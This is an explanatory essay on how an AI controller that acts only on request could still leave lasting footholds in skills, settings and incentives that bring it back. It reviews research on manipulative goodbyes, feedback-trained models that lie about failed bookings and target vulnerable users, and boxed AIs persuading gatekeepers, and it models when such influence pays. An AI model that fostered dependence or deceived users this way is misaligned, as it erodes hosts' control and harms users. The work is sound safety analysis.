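# Non-technical footholds an AI controller can leave after an invited intervention

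## What can remain after an invited AI's access has been revoked?

An invited AI controller is an AI system that may act in the affairs of a person or organisation only when they ask it to, and must leave when the work is done. The person or organisation that asks is the host, and the members of the host's staff whose work the controller helps with are the operators. The arrangement comes from proposals for AI systems much more capable than the people they serve. Its attraction is that the host decides when the controller comes in and when it leaves, however capable the controller is.

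Request-gated authority is permission that exists only after the host makes a request and lapses when the task ends or the host withdraws it. An invited intervention is one period of action under this authority, from request to revocation. When it ends, the host cancels the controller's accounts and keys, and the controller can do nothing more until someone asks again.

Even after the controller has lost all access, its earlier visit can affect how soon it returns, because the host may have changed. Its operators may no longer be able to do a job they used to do alone, or its paperwork may now steer them towards asking for help. A non-technical foothold is a lasting change in people, rules, settings or incentives that makes another invitation more likely and that no inventory of accounts and keys would list.

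### The paramecium, the electrician and the surgeon

The idea that a powerful AI should wait for an invitation owes much to a series of online essays about "boundaries" that the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch began in 2022. In *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, Critch defines a boundary as the part of a living system that approximately causally separates its inside from the rest of the world. Examples include cell membranes, garden fences and national borders. Each boundary has a passive side, through which the world affects the system (its perceptions), and an active side, through which the system affects the world (its actions). The inside and boundary together follow a decision rule that uses the system's present inner state, actions and perceptions to produce its next inner state and actions.

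Critch then measures how far outside influence gets past the boundary. He calls the quantity infiltration, and it is a conditional mutual information, a standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another when a third is already known:

infiltration = I(next inner state and actions ; surroundings | present inner state, actions and perceptions)

Infiltration is how much the surroundings could improve an observer's prediction of the system's next move. The observer is assumed to know everything inside the system and everything it perceives already. If the surroundings could add nothing to the prediction, infiltration is zero and the boundary is intact.

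Crossing a boundary need not violate it. In Critch's example, two paramecia (single-celled organisms), Alex and Bailey, exchange DNA, which requires Alex to get through Bailey's membrane. Critch counts no violation if Alex leaves Bailey's decision rule running and Bailey opens up in accordance with that rule. A few weeks later, in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, Critch (2022) gave the example of a home electrician, who repairs the wiring when the householder asks but may not enter uninvited to unplug a heater, even if that would prevent electrical trouble. This example includes most of what request-gated authority involves, since the request lets the electrician in and its scope limits what the electrician may do once inside.

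The second source is David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and leads an AI safety programme with UK government funding. In the 2024 dialogue *What does davidad want from «boundaries»?* he says he wants to formalise injunctions against doing harm, against disrespecting autonomy and, at the most ambitious, against shutting humans out of cooperation. He mainly means humans' boundaries, though he accepts that institutions and nations may have them too. In his best-known example, a patient with a cancerous tumour consents to surgery. An AI ordered to keep blades out of people's skin would stop the operation, and neither patient nor surgeon could prevent this, unless the AI also recognised some protocol by which people can open their own boundaries. In the dialogue, davidad credits the idea of such protocols to Critch and says he does not currently see how to fill in their mathematical details.

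davidad had earlier added a time limit. *A list of core AI safety problems*, which he published in 2023, would keep a superintelligent system in a box and take from it only plans that solve bounded tasks over finite horizons without violating the natural boundaries of humans. In place of a shutdown button he proposes a shutdown timer, so that people can change course periodically. Neither he nor Critch describes exactly a controller that comes on call and hands back its keys. Request-gated authority puts Critch's consented crossing together with davidad's limit on time. The opposite design also has its defenders: Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) proposes a superhuman system that keeps the peace between states on a standing mandate, and that stops invasions whether or not anyone has called it.

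The boundaries idea has a gap that davidad himself has pointed out. In January 2024, a commenter on the post *Agent membranes/boundaries and formalizing “safety”* raised several awkward cases, and davidad answered each. He said that a gift of food the person would have bought anyway probably violates nothing, so long as the person keeps the usual control over accepting it. A bad trade that someone will accept because of an advertisement they have just seen is "definitely not" a violation. He said it might be one if the party offering the trade also showed the advertisement. He called this a weak point of the concept and asked for further criteria against psychological harm.

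Critch's formula shows why the weak point is there. It counts as infiltration only what reaches the system by some route other than its perceptions. Advice, a demonstration or a handier form all arrive as perceptions, so they add nothing to infiltration, however much they change what the person does next. One of davidad's proposed remedies is to forbid autonomous superhuman systems from communicating with humans at all. That might suit an isolated machine, but a controller working beside operators in a control room could hardly do its job without communicating with them, and footholds form through this ordinary communication.

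### What a credential audit can and cannot find

When an intervention ends, the host needs to know that the controller has gone. A credential audit checks whether the host has removed every account, key, session, permission and program that the controller received or left behind.

Fully removing an AI's access takes work, and organisations get it wrong. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) sorts 695 publicly documented incidents with AI agents into twelve kinds of failure. In 44 of the incidents, authority that people had granted for one purpose spread to another. Microsoft's Copilot assistant kept returning cached material from more than 20,000 code repositories after their owners had made them private or deleted them. Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access when it took on a bug fix, bypassed the two-person sign-off that production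 changes normally need, and took down a cloud service in mainland China for about thirteen hours. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of open problems, adds two remnants that are harder to track down: a second agent may carry on as if consent still held, and outside recipients may already have stored the data.

Standards bodies and researchers are working on this side of the problem. In the concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the US standards agency NIST invited comments on how to identify, authorise and audit agents and how to prevent their actions from being disowned. It received over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) surveys 21 papers and open-source systems and finds four recurring concerns: little effort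 for the user in setting permissions, formally grounded policies, deterministic enforcement, and continuous user control over policies already set. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which draws on interviews and a survey, comes closer to the present subject. It recommends that permission systems distinguish between what an agent can do and what its user wants. But this recommendation takes the user's request as given, so it doesn't help when a user asks for more because of what the agent did last time.

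Even if all of this work succeeds and the audit is perfect, the audit can still miss every foothold. It checks only that everything the controller owned, or the host lent to it, is gone. A foothold can be a change in something that belongs to the host, such as an operator's skill that has grown rusty, an incident form or a bonus scheme. Revocation leaves these changes in place because the host is fully entitled to keep the things that changed.

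Some of these changes leave a technical trace. An alarm threshold, for example, is a number in a configuration file, so comparing the file before and after the intervention would show the new value. This check is separate from a credential audit, and its result needs interpretation because the new value may be the repair the host asked for.

### Four kinds of foothold

A host has become dependent on a controller if it does worse without the controller than it did before the controller first came. Doing better with help than without it is not enough to count as dependence. For example, a father might have his daughter take over his online banking for a year while he is ill. By the time he recovers and she hands it back, the bank has redesigned its site and he no longer remembers how to set up a payment he used to make every month.

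A commenter under *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation*, a 2023 overview of the essays by Critch, davidad and others, describes an extreme case of dependence. An AI automates the entire economy, waits until people can no longer run things themselves, and then stops maintaining the machinery. People die, although the AI has crossed nobody's boundary. The reply in the thread is that an AI that had promised its support and then withdrew it would be breaking an agreement, which is a kind of theft. That may be true, but it addresses only the withdrawal. People lost the ability to run things earlier, while the AI was still keeping its promise.

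Changed defaults and workflows can preserve influence even when the hosts still know how to do the work themselves. Suppose a consultant helps an office through a difficult purchase and also revises its purchasing form, adding a line for "external review" with the consultant's firm already filled in. Any clerk could delete the entry, but most will leave it, so each purchase will begin with a call to the firm unless someone makes the effort to prevent it.

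Changed alarm thresholds can alter how often something appears to need attention, even if the host's habits and paperwork stay the same. Suppose a technician servicing a household burglar alarm makes the motion sensor more sensitive, and the cat now sets it off twice a week. The family has always phoned the firm when the alarm rings, so they now phone twice a week, although there are no more burglars than before.

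An invited intervention can leave behind new incentives to ask for help. For example, a company might hire a lawyer for a single dispute and afterwards adopt an informal rule that nobody who consulted the lawyer is blamed if a contract goes bad. Managers who can read a contract themselves might then start sending routine ones out for review. This is sensible for the managers, since it protects them from blame and the company pays for it.

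The four overlap, and one can contribute to another. The father who keeps phoning his daughter gets less practice using the bank's website, and clerks who follow a form for long enough may forget how they bought things without it.

### Three ways a foothold can come about

The sensitive alarm described earlier could also be found in a workplace that an AI controller has visited. The controller may have lowered the alarm's threshold because it predicted that more alarms would bring more invitations. Suspicious hosts look for this kind of intended foothold.

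The controller may also have had no such plan. Suppose a developer trains its controllers partly on customer ratings, or keeps only the versions that customers call back most often. A version that happens to leave alarms a little too sensitive gets more return calls, so the developer keeps it. After enough rounds the habit becomes widespread, although no controller represented it as a means to anything and nobody at the developer wanted it.

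Alternatively, the threshold may have been too high, causing the host to miss faults until the controller corrected it. The correction rightly produced more alarms, which led to more requests, so the foothold was an ordinary by-product of honest, good help.

This last origin may well be the most common, and there is some evidence that it occurs. Wang and colleagues coded 54 of their incidents as unhealthy dependency, which they keep separate from the 44 cases of overextended authority. One is the death of a Tesla driver who had used Autopilot regularly for months. On his final trip, Autopilot was engaged for 37 minutes, and his hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. Wang and colleagues attribute this habit to the months in which the system had performed as expected. These counts come from press reports and don't measure how common such failures are. Only five of the 54 incidents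 resemble a worker who stops supervising a machine, while the other 49 involve lower-autonomy systems, mostly chatbots that people confided in or grew attached to.

A time limit does not solve the problem either. In a comment on davidad's 2023 list, one reader argued that a plan with a short horizon is less likely to aim to change people's values, but conceded that some interference with values "will inevitably happen" before those people set the terms of the next plan.

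A foothold's origin matters for blame and for what a host or developer should do about it, but it doesn't change how the foothold works. For example, the family with the cat would phone just as often whatever the fitter had intended.

### An invented electricity network

The following case is invented, and its figures come from no study. It recurs throughout because it keeps the quantities simple.

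A company that runs a regional electricity network invites an AI controller into its operations for 20 weeks, then revokes all its access. A credential audit finds that none of the controller's accounts or keys still work and none of its programs are still running. Six months after the audit, the company makes 80 requests a month for outside help, up from 20 before the invitation, although the number of real faults on the network has stayed at 100 a month throughout.

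Requests have quadrupled from 20 to 80 a month, while the problem they are meant to address has not changed. Some of the extra 60 may be induced requests, meaning requests that the company would not have made if the earlier intervention had left its skills, settings and incentives unchanged. Induced requests are hard to measure because nobody observes the counterfactual request rate, which is the number of requests the company would have made in the same month without the intervention's influence. The old figure of 20 is a natural first guess, but it may be too low, since the company may have been struggling alone before with faults it should have passed on.

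Even with better measurement, it would still not be obvious whether the company or the controller is deciding when the controller comes back. Employees with the authority to invite the controller made all 80 requests. It never entered uninvited, and it left when its time was up. As the rule is written, it still has authority only when the company asks. But the company now asks four times as often, possibly because of the controller's own visit.

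## Why would a controller that acts only on request influence the requests?

### The oracle nobody dares to turn off

A decade before Critch's essays on boundaries, Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom at the University of Oxford were studying an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), they called it an oracle and thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI, but still potentially dangerous.

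Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, considers a boxed AI that can communicate only by text. The obvious danger is that it persuades someone to let it out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, had tested this by playing the AI against human gatekeepers, who would win ten dollars if they kept him in. In three of five attempts, the gatekeeper released him. Armstrong also mentions the danger that, without escaping, the oracle might become so important to the economy or to society "that we dare not turn it off".

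Armstrong's precautions do little about this second danger. He suggests checking a random sample of the oracle's answers, using questions that people could have solved themselves given enough time. That would expose an oracle that lies, but a truthful one would pass, giving people good reason to rely on it. Limiting the answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" would slow down any attempt at persuasion, though he concedes that the content of the answers could still influence the direction of human development. He also suggests resetting the oracle after every run so that it doesn't remember earlier questions. This prevents some long-term plans but doesn't change the habits of the people who asked the questions.

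Armstrong lists dependence on an oracle as a danger but doesn't give the oracle a reason to cause it. An oracle or an invited controller could become indispensable by doing its job well. Whether a controller would also gain from making itself needed depends on what it values and how far ahead it looks.

### When influence pays

Suppose a controller's objective assigns a value r to each request from a host and discounts future value by a factor g, between 0 and 1, for each month of delay. Something two months away therefore counts g² times as much as the same thing now. During a visit, the controller can do something that raises the chance of a request in every later month by a small amount d. Doing so reduces the value it achieves now by c, perhaps because it does the present job a little less well.

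Next month's extra chance of a request is worth d·r, which counts today as g·d·r. The month after adds g²·d·r, the next g³·d·r, and so on. Adding up the whole series shows that influence pays when

g·d·r / (1 − g) > c

Setting r = 1 measures the controller's losses and gains in requests. With g = 0.95 and d = 0.02, the left side is 0.38. A rise of two percentage points in the monthly chance of a request produces about one extra request every four years, which no host would notice in its records. Yet the controller would gain by giving up anything less than 38% of a request's value to get that rise.

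The limit depends heavily on g. It is almost two requests at g = 0.99, only 0.02 at g = 0.5, and zero at g = 0, because a controller that gives no weight to later periods has nothing to gain from them. The limit also depends on how long the foothold lasts. If the foothold's effect on requests shrinks by a tenth each month, the limit at g = 0.95 drops from 0.38 to 0.13.

The same calculation works for numbers of requests as well as chances. The hypothetical electricity company makes 60 more requests a month than before the controller's visit. If the visit caused all of them and the increase lasted, it would be worth 1,140 requests to the controller at g = 0.95. This is an upper limit, since some of the 60 may not be induced requests.

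All this assumes that r is positive, which can be true even if the developer didn't build the controller to value invitations. A controller whose only goal is to prevent power cuts can do so only while the company has it in, so invitations help it achieve that goal. Invitations would be useful for the same reason to a controller whose goal was to divert the company's money. Any goal that the controller can pursue only when invited makes r positive, whether the goal is good or bad.

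The controller would lose this incentive if it also cared about the company's ability to manage alone and counted any damage to that ability as part of c, provided the developer gave this concern the right weight. But much of the appeal of making a powerful AI wait for an invitation was that the host would stay in charge even if the developer had got the AI's goals somewhat wrong. If the rule works only when the goals are right, it adds much less protection than it seemed to.

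Penalizing the controller for each request can reverse the problem by giving it a reason to prevent requests. Suppose the developer subtracts 1.5 for every request that was worth 1. Each request now leaves the controller 0.5 worse off, and by the same formula it would gain up to 0.19 from anything that lowered the chance of a request by two points. It could raise an alarm threshold so that the operators never see certain faults, or tell them that a fault isn't worth a call. A penalty of exactly 1 would remove both incentives only if every request were worth the same, and a major fault and a routine check are unlikely to be. With a flat penalty, the controller would have reason to encourage the requests it values most and discourage the rest.

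Another remedy the formula suggests is a myopic objective, which counts only the present task and so sets g to zero. (Counterfactual oracles, which developers would reward only when nobody reads the answer, are another attempt to break the link between influence and reward.) Setting g to zero in a program is easy, but getting a system to behave as if g were zero has proved harder, partly because training can favour influence that the system has no reason to seek.

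### Selection needs no goal

A small calculation shows how quickly footholds can spread when a developer keeps whichever controllers customers call back most often.

Suppose a developer has two variants of a controller in use, and hosts re-invite the first 70% of the time and the second 60%. After each round of visits, the developer withdraws the controllers that hosts did not re-invite and replaces them with copies of the ones they did, in proportion to their numbers. The ratio of the first variant to the second then grows by a factor of 0.70/0.60, or 7/6, every round.

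If the 70% variant starts as 1% of the controllers in use, its ratio to the others is 1 to 99. After 30 rounds that ratio has grown by a factor of (7/6)³⁰, or about 102, so it is 102 to 99 and the variant makes up about 51% of controllers. Its share grows slowly at first and is only 9% after 15 rounds, but it reaches 99% after 60.

This calculation doesn't include discounting or the controllers' goals, so both variants could be perfectly myopic. The ten-point difference might come from better repairs, a friendlier manner or a habit of leaving alarms a little too sensitive. The developer's method doesn't distinguish between these causes because it measures only how often each variant is called back.

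Plumbers and dentists have always depended on repeat business, and their customers mostly get decent work. Repeat business is a useful sign of quality when customers can judge the work and the work doesn't create the need for the next visit. But a host that calls in a controller much more capable than its own staff may struggle to judge the work, or to tell whether the last visit created the need for this one. However, the calculation assumes that the 70% and 60% stay fixed. If hosts noticed how sensitive the alarms were and stopped calling, the variant would lose its advantage.

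### A learner built to ignore the future

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) describe an experiment that brings discounting and selection together. They studied auto-induced distributional shift, their term for a change that an algorithm's own behaviour causes in the data it later receives. For instance, a news recommender can get better at predicting clicks by learning about its readers, or by showing them things that make them more predictable. The shift can also be welcome, as when a collision alarm helps drivers crash less.

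Krueger and colleagues call an existing incentive hidden if the learner behaves as if it were not there, and revealed if the learner would learn to act on it given enough training. They worry that a developer may rely on an incentive staying hidden without knowing what keeps it hidden.

The test for this is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The learner gets the following rewards.

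| Previous move | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the learner's reward by 0.5 in the present round and raises it by 1 in the next. By the reasoning above, a learner should cooperate only if it gives the next round a weight of more than 0.5. Krueger and colleagues set the weight to zero, so the learner ought to defect every time. Despite its friendly name, cooperating is the failure here, because it means the learner gives something up now to improve its own position later, which its designers had tried to rule out.

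The learner had a single adjustable number, which set its probability of defecting. When Krueger and colleagues trained it in the ordinary way, it almost always defected, as intended. Then they added population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel. It periodically replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of learners from the best-performing fifth and slightly alters settings such as the learning rate. The rewards did not change, and the weight on future rewards was still zero, but with large populations the learners often cooperated.

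One explanation is that the replacement step operates over a longer period than the learner does, so it favors learners that give up immediate reward for later reward. But the failure also appeared when replacement happened after every round, which removes the longer period. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a correlation also contributes. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated just before, so it is now receiving the benefit and appears to perform well.

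The researchers tested each explanation separately. With a different outer training method that summed rewards over a set number of rounds, cooperation appeared only when that number was greater than one. They also tried Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each move, with no outer layer and the weight on the future still at zero. In three of five runs, the learner settled into cooperating 80–90% of the time. Myopic settings therefore did not reliably produce myopic behaviour, even in a game with two moves.

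Population-based training closely resembles the developer's practice of withdrawing unpopular controllers and copying popular ones. It also suggests a countermeasure, which Krueger and colleagues call context swapping. They moved learners between copies of the game, so that the benefit of a learner's sacrifice went to whichever learner came next. This brought cooperation down to nearly the level of ordinary training in most cases, although it still reached as much as 20% with ten learners and replacement after every round. The equivalent for controllers would be to send each host a different variant every time, so that a variant that left a foothold would not benefit from it.

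Context swapping did not work well in the more realistic test, a simulated news service. There, showing readers a topic raised their interest in it, and readers who disliked what they saw used the service less. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made readers' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only once recommenders were more than 60% accurate.

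These are toy systems, and Krueger and colleagues deliberately made it possible to shift the readers in the simulation. The results can't be used to estimate how often a modern controller would behave this way, but they show that the choice of training procedure can bring out an incentive that the reward settings were supposed to exclude. Krueger and colleagues also point out that hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, which may still happen incidentally, like the footholds that honest help leaves behind.

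### Training on users' approval

The same question arises in a less artificial form with language models, because developers can train them on their users' reactions. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that is now well behind the frontier. A second language model played the users and supplied the ratings. In each round, Llama learned from conversations that had received a clear thumbs up or thumbs down, and the next round began with the updated model.

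One of their four settings is especially relevant here. A user asks the model to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returns an error that the user can't see. Users gave poor ratings when the model admitted the error. Over training, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through, and also to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in this weather. When it could not satisfy a request, it had learned to weaken the user's wish to make it. A penalty per request would encourage influence in the same direction.

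Williams and colleagues then tried using a separate model to filter out training conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully. In the booking setting this stopped the lies, but the trained model began steering users away from booking, which is harder to notice. They also tried mixing in ordinary safety training, up to three-quarters of the data, but this did not help much in the therapy chatbot setting, where they examined it most closely.

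The therapy setting also showed that such behaviour can be limited to a few users. Williams and colleagues made only 2% of the simulated users willing to reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and to encourage their drug use or violence, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language were no worse than before training. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would have missed the problem, and could also miss a controller that left footholds only in the few hosts most likely to develop them.

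There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. No real people took part. Most of the training counted rewards only one or two exchanges ahead, so it gave no reward for a user returning the next month. When Williams and colleagues extended the horizon to ten steps, training became unstable and they saw no clear increase in harmful behaviour. They attribute this to the weakness of their method and expect longer horizons to make manipulation more effective as methods improve, which is plausible but still a prediction.

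Other work makes the user's return the explicit target. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) concerns a system that recommends Pins, the image posts on Pinterest. Its ideal objective gives a reward of 1 if the user comes back and is active within a set time, and 0 otherwise. It sums these rewards using a discount factor between 0 and 1. The reward for a return is the r of the earlier derivation, here equal to 1, and the discount factor is g. The discount factor can be exactly 1, in which case a distant return counts as much as an immediate one. The paper then replaces this ideal with a proxy based on what users do after opening a recommended Pin, such as clicking, saving or downloading. People may return because they like the pictures, so the objective doesn't imply that the recommender manipulates anyone. But a developer who gave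 a controller the same objective would be rewarding footholds as well as good service.

For conversational AI, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the best evidence that a model's manner affects people's wish to return. The paper uses "sycophancy" to mean excessive agreement and flattery. The 11 models tested approved of users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had voted that the poster was in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. A preprint of the same work (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) dates the tests to between March and August 2025, so the exact rates may not hold for current models.

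Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, with 804 and 801 people, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel and read a reply that approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model that the researchers had instructed to approve or disapprove. Afterwards, participants rated how likely they were to use the source again for similar questions.

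Approval raised that rating by 13% both in the live conversations and in the experiment with 804 people. In the remaining experiment, where some participants believed that a person had written the reply, it raised the rating by about one point on a seven-point scale. Yet in the live conversations, the approving model's users came away 25% more convinced that they were right and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. A developer who treated a wish to return as proof of good advice would therefore have wrongly chosen the approving model.

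The 13% figure is based on what people said they would do. Cheng and colleagues did not check whether they came back. The study also had no neutral condition, because readers tended to take neutral replies as approval. The figure is therefore the gap between a model that took the participant's side and one that told them they were wrong, and some of that gap may come from people avoiding a model that had just criticized them.

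### Chatbots that won't say goodbye

An invited intervention has to end, and a controller could also try to influence the host at that moment. Companion chatbots, which companies sell as friends or partners, provide some evidence of how. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, sent 200 goodbyes to each of six popular apps after short conversations. On five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. Some chatbots protested that the user was leaving too soon, and others tried to make the user feel guilty or hinted at something the user would miss.

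The sixth app, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies. Its maker is a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose. One app can't establish why the others differ, but it shows that a companion chatbot can let people leave.

De Freitas and colleagues then measured the effect of these replies on 1,161 people who had chatted with an experimental companion for 15 minutes. After an ordinary farewell, participants sent an average of 0.23 further messages and stayed for 16 seconds. When the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing before they left, they sent 3.60 messages and stayed for 98 seconds. This reply worked through curiosity rather than enjoyment, while pleading and possessive replies worked partly by making people angry enough to answer back. A later experiment found the curiosity-based reply equally effective after only five minutes of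 conversation.

Tactics that prolong one visit may make another invitation less likely. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues showed 1,137 people one of these farewells and asked whether they would consider giving up the app. On a 100-point scale, their intention to quit averaged 46 after a neutral farewell, 70 after the chatbot pleaded that it existed only for them, and 74 after it grabbed the user's arm in a role-played gesture. So a controller that clung to its host too openly might lose the next invitation. The curiosity hook is more troubling, since it kept people longest and left their intention to quit at 43, statistically no different from the neutral farewell. That result shows only that the hook did no harm to future use, not that it made people more eager to come back.

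Accounts from regular users offer more evidence about returning, though they can't show how common the experience is. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), people describe companion chatbots that expressed needs of their own and made them feel responsible, including one that constantly asked its user to reassure it of her love. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on such chatbots, one user reports, "I kept renewing the paid plan because losing access felt unbearable." Each renewal was a request the user chose to make and paid for, but going without the chatbot had come to feel unbearable.

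Not everyone responds this way. One participant in the interviews for *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) learned about manipulative goodbyes and started avoiding the apps because of them. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites a study in which five weeks of social and emotional AI use increased people's attachment but not their dependence. Attachment is also a poor model for an electricity company, whose operators are unlikely to call in a controller because they miss it. They are more likely to call it in because they have lost the skills to manage without it, which requires no emotional pressure.

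### Has an AI system ever secured its own return on purpose?

None of these studies documents an AI system that deliberately arranged for people to invite it back. But they weren't designed to look for such a case, so the lack of examples is weak evidence that it has never happened.

In the nearest experiment, reported in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people made hypothetical decisions with the help of an AI agent. Some of the agents had secret instructions to steer people towards a harmful option. In the financial scenarios, one such option was a product designed to create dependence. People moved towards a harmful financial choice in about 60% of cases with these agents, compared with 28.3% (results section) or 35.8% (abstract) with a neutral agent. Most participants still found the manipulative agents helpful. So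 people can be steered towards dependence without noticing, but these agents had been instructed to do this, and the dependence was on a product, not on the agent.

Users have also campaigned for a model's return without any sign that the model had sought this. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examines 1,482 posts from 381 accounts that used the hashtag #keep4o over nine days in August 2025 to call on OpenAI to keep its model GPT-4o.

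A rise in requests would not be enough to prove intent. An investigator would also need to show that the system represented the later invitation and acted as it did because of it. Williams and colleagues found that reading a system's reasoning is an unreliable way to show this. When they let their trained models reason in private before answering, the models almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's own well-being. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a model's answer, so neither an innocent explanation nor a sinister one would settle what a controller intended. Krueger's learner contained only one number and had no reasoning to read, yet it gave up immediate reward for the benefit of later rounds.

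## How does help leave operators less able to work alone?

An operator who can no longer clear a fault alone will call the controller back, whether or not the controller intended this. Operators can become less able in several ways, and a company that mistakes one for another may pay for the wrong remedy.

### Why an operator calls

Suppose an operator at the invented electricity company must choose between fixing a fault alone and calling for outside help. The fees and paperwork for a call are equivalent to three hours of work. Working alone takes one hour, and a failed attempt adds ten hours of repairs. If the operator has an 85% chance of success, working alone takes 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5 hours on average, so the operator has no reason to call.

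If a loss of skill lowers the operators' chance of success to 75%, working alone takes 3.5 hours on average and calling for help becomes faster.

Becoming less willing to persist has the same effect, even if the operator's skill is intact. The chance of success is still 85%, but an hour of unaided work now feels like two, so the job seems to take 3.5 hours. An operator who loses confidence also keeps their skill, but calls for help because they believe they would succeed 75% of the time, when the true figure is 85%.

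Finally, the company may have lost organisational knowledge. The operator hasn't changed, but used to have an 85% chance of success by asking a colleague who has since left, or by following a written procedure that nobody has kept up to date. Without that help, the chance is 75%.

In each case, the company's records show a call about a fault its operators used to fix. Practice might help operators who have lost a skill, but confident experts who have lost a manual need it back.

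### Twelve problems with help and three without

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that tested skill and persistence in 1,222 people recruited online.

In the first experiment, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems. One group had GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12. The model already had each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and the group did the last three problems alone. A control group did all 15 without help. Anyone could skip a problem, and pay did not depend on correct answers. Because a wrong answer carried no penalty, Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

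The table gives the average results for the final three problems in each experiment, when nobody had help.

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (fractions) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second (fractions) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third (reading) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the harm. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people in the AI group who couldn't do fractions could pass that test with the AI's help. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members, while most of the weakest in the AI group stayed in.

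The second experiment, with 667 people, dealt with this by basing the exclusions on three easy problems that everyone did before any help was available. Participants then did 11 problems with or without the AI and three alone. The control group also had a sidebar, which contained solutions they had already seen, so both groups lost something from the screen before the final problems. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6 but remained statistically significant. The gap in skipping shrank to 3 points and could easily have been due to chance.

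In the third experiment, 201 people received five reading comprehension questions with or without help, then three to do alone. Both measures showed clear gaps, although any answer given within five seconds counted as a skip.

The evidence that help reduced unaided performance is fairly strong, since the reduction appeared in all three experiments. The evidence on persistence is weaker, because the better-designed fractions experiment did not clearly confirm the finding, though the reading experiment did.

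Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers in seconds come to expect tasks to take less time. Unaided work then feels harder, so asking for help becomes more attractive, and each use strengthens the effect. They did not test this explanation. They also can't say whether the losses lasted, because they tested people immediately after removing the AI, in sessions of about 15 minutes. Some participants may simply have been annoyed at losing a machine that was doing their work, which is quite different from losing a list of solutions they had already read.

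### Answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked participants in the AI group how they had used the AI. 61% said they had mainly asked for answers and 27% for hints or clarification, while 12% had not used it. Those who asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%. Those who asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, about the same as the control group.

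But the participants chose how to use the AI, so the gap may partly reflect how they already differed. The people who ignored it solved 89% of the final problems, 12 points more than the control group. Both groups had worked unaided, so the people who ignored the AI were probably better at the task or more motivated, and the people who asked it for answers may have been less so. The groups did about equally well on the three easy problems at the start, which counts against this explanation, but three easy problems can't reveal small differences between people.

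A stronger test assigns the type of help at random, as Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised it and then took an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled one they had just practised.

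Some classes practised with only their books and notes. Others also had a plain chatbot built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. A third group had a guided tutor built on the same model. The tutor had correct solutions and a list of common mistakes supplied by teachers, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

During practice, students with the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and students with the guided tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, the plain chatbot group scored 17% lower than the control group. The control group averaged about 32 out of 100, so this was a difference of about five points. The guided tutor group did about as well as the control group.

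The tutor differed from the chatbot in accuracy as well as in giving hints. The working-paper version, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, reports that the plain chatbot answered correctly only 51% of the time, so its users might have done badly because they had learned its mistakes. To check this, Bastani and colleagues compared students' results on exam problems whose practice versions the chatbot often got wrong with their results on those it usually got right. The chatbot's logical errors made no significant difference to its users' exam results, although weak evidence suggested that its arithmetic errors did. Bastani and colleagues favor the explanation that students used the chatbot as a crutch, most often asking it "What is the answer?"

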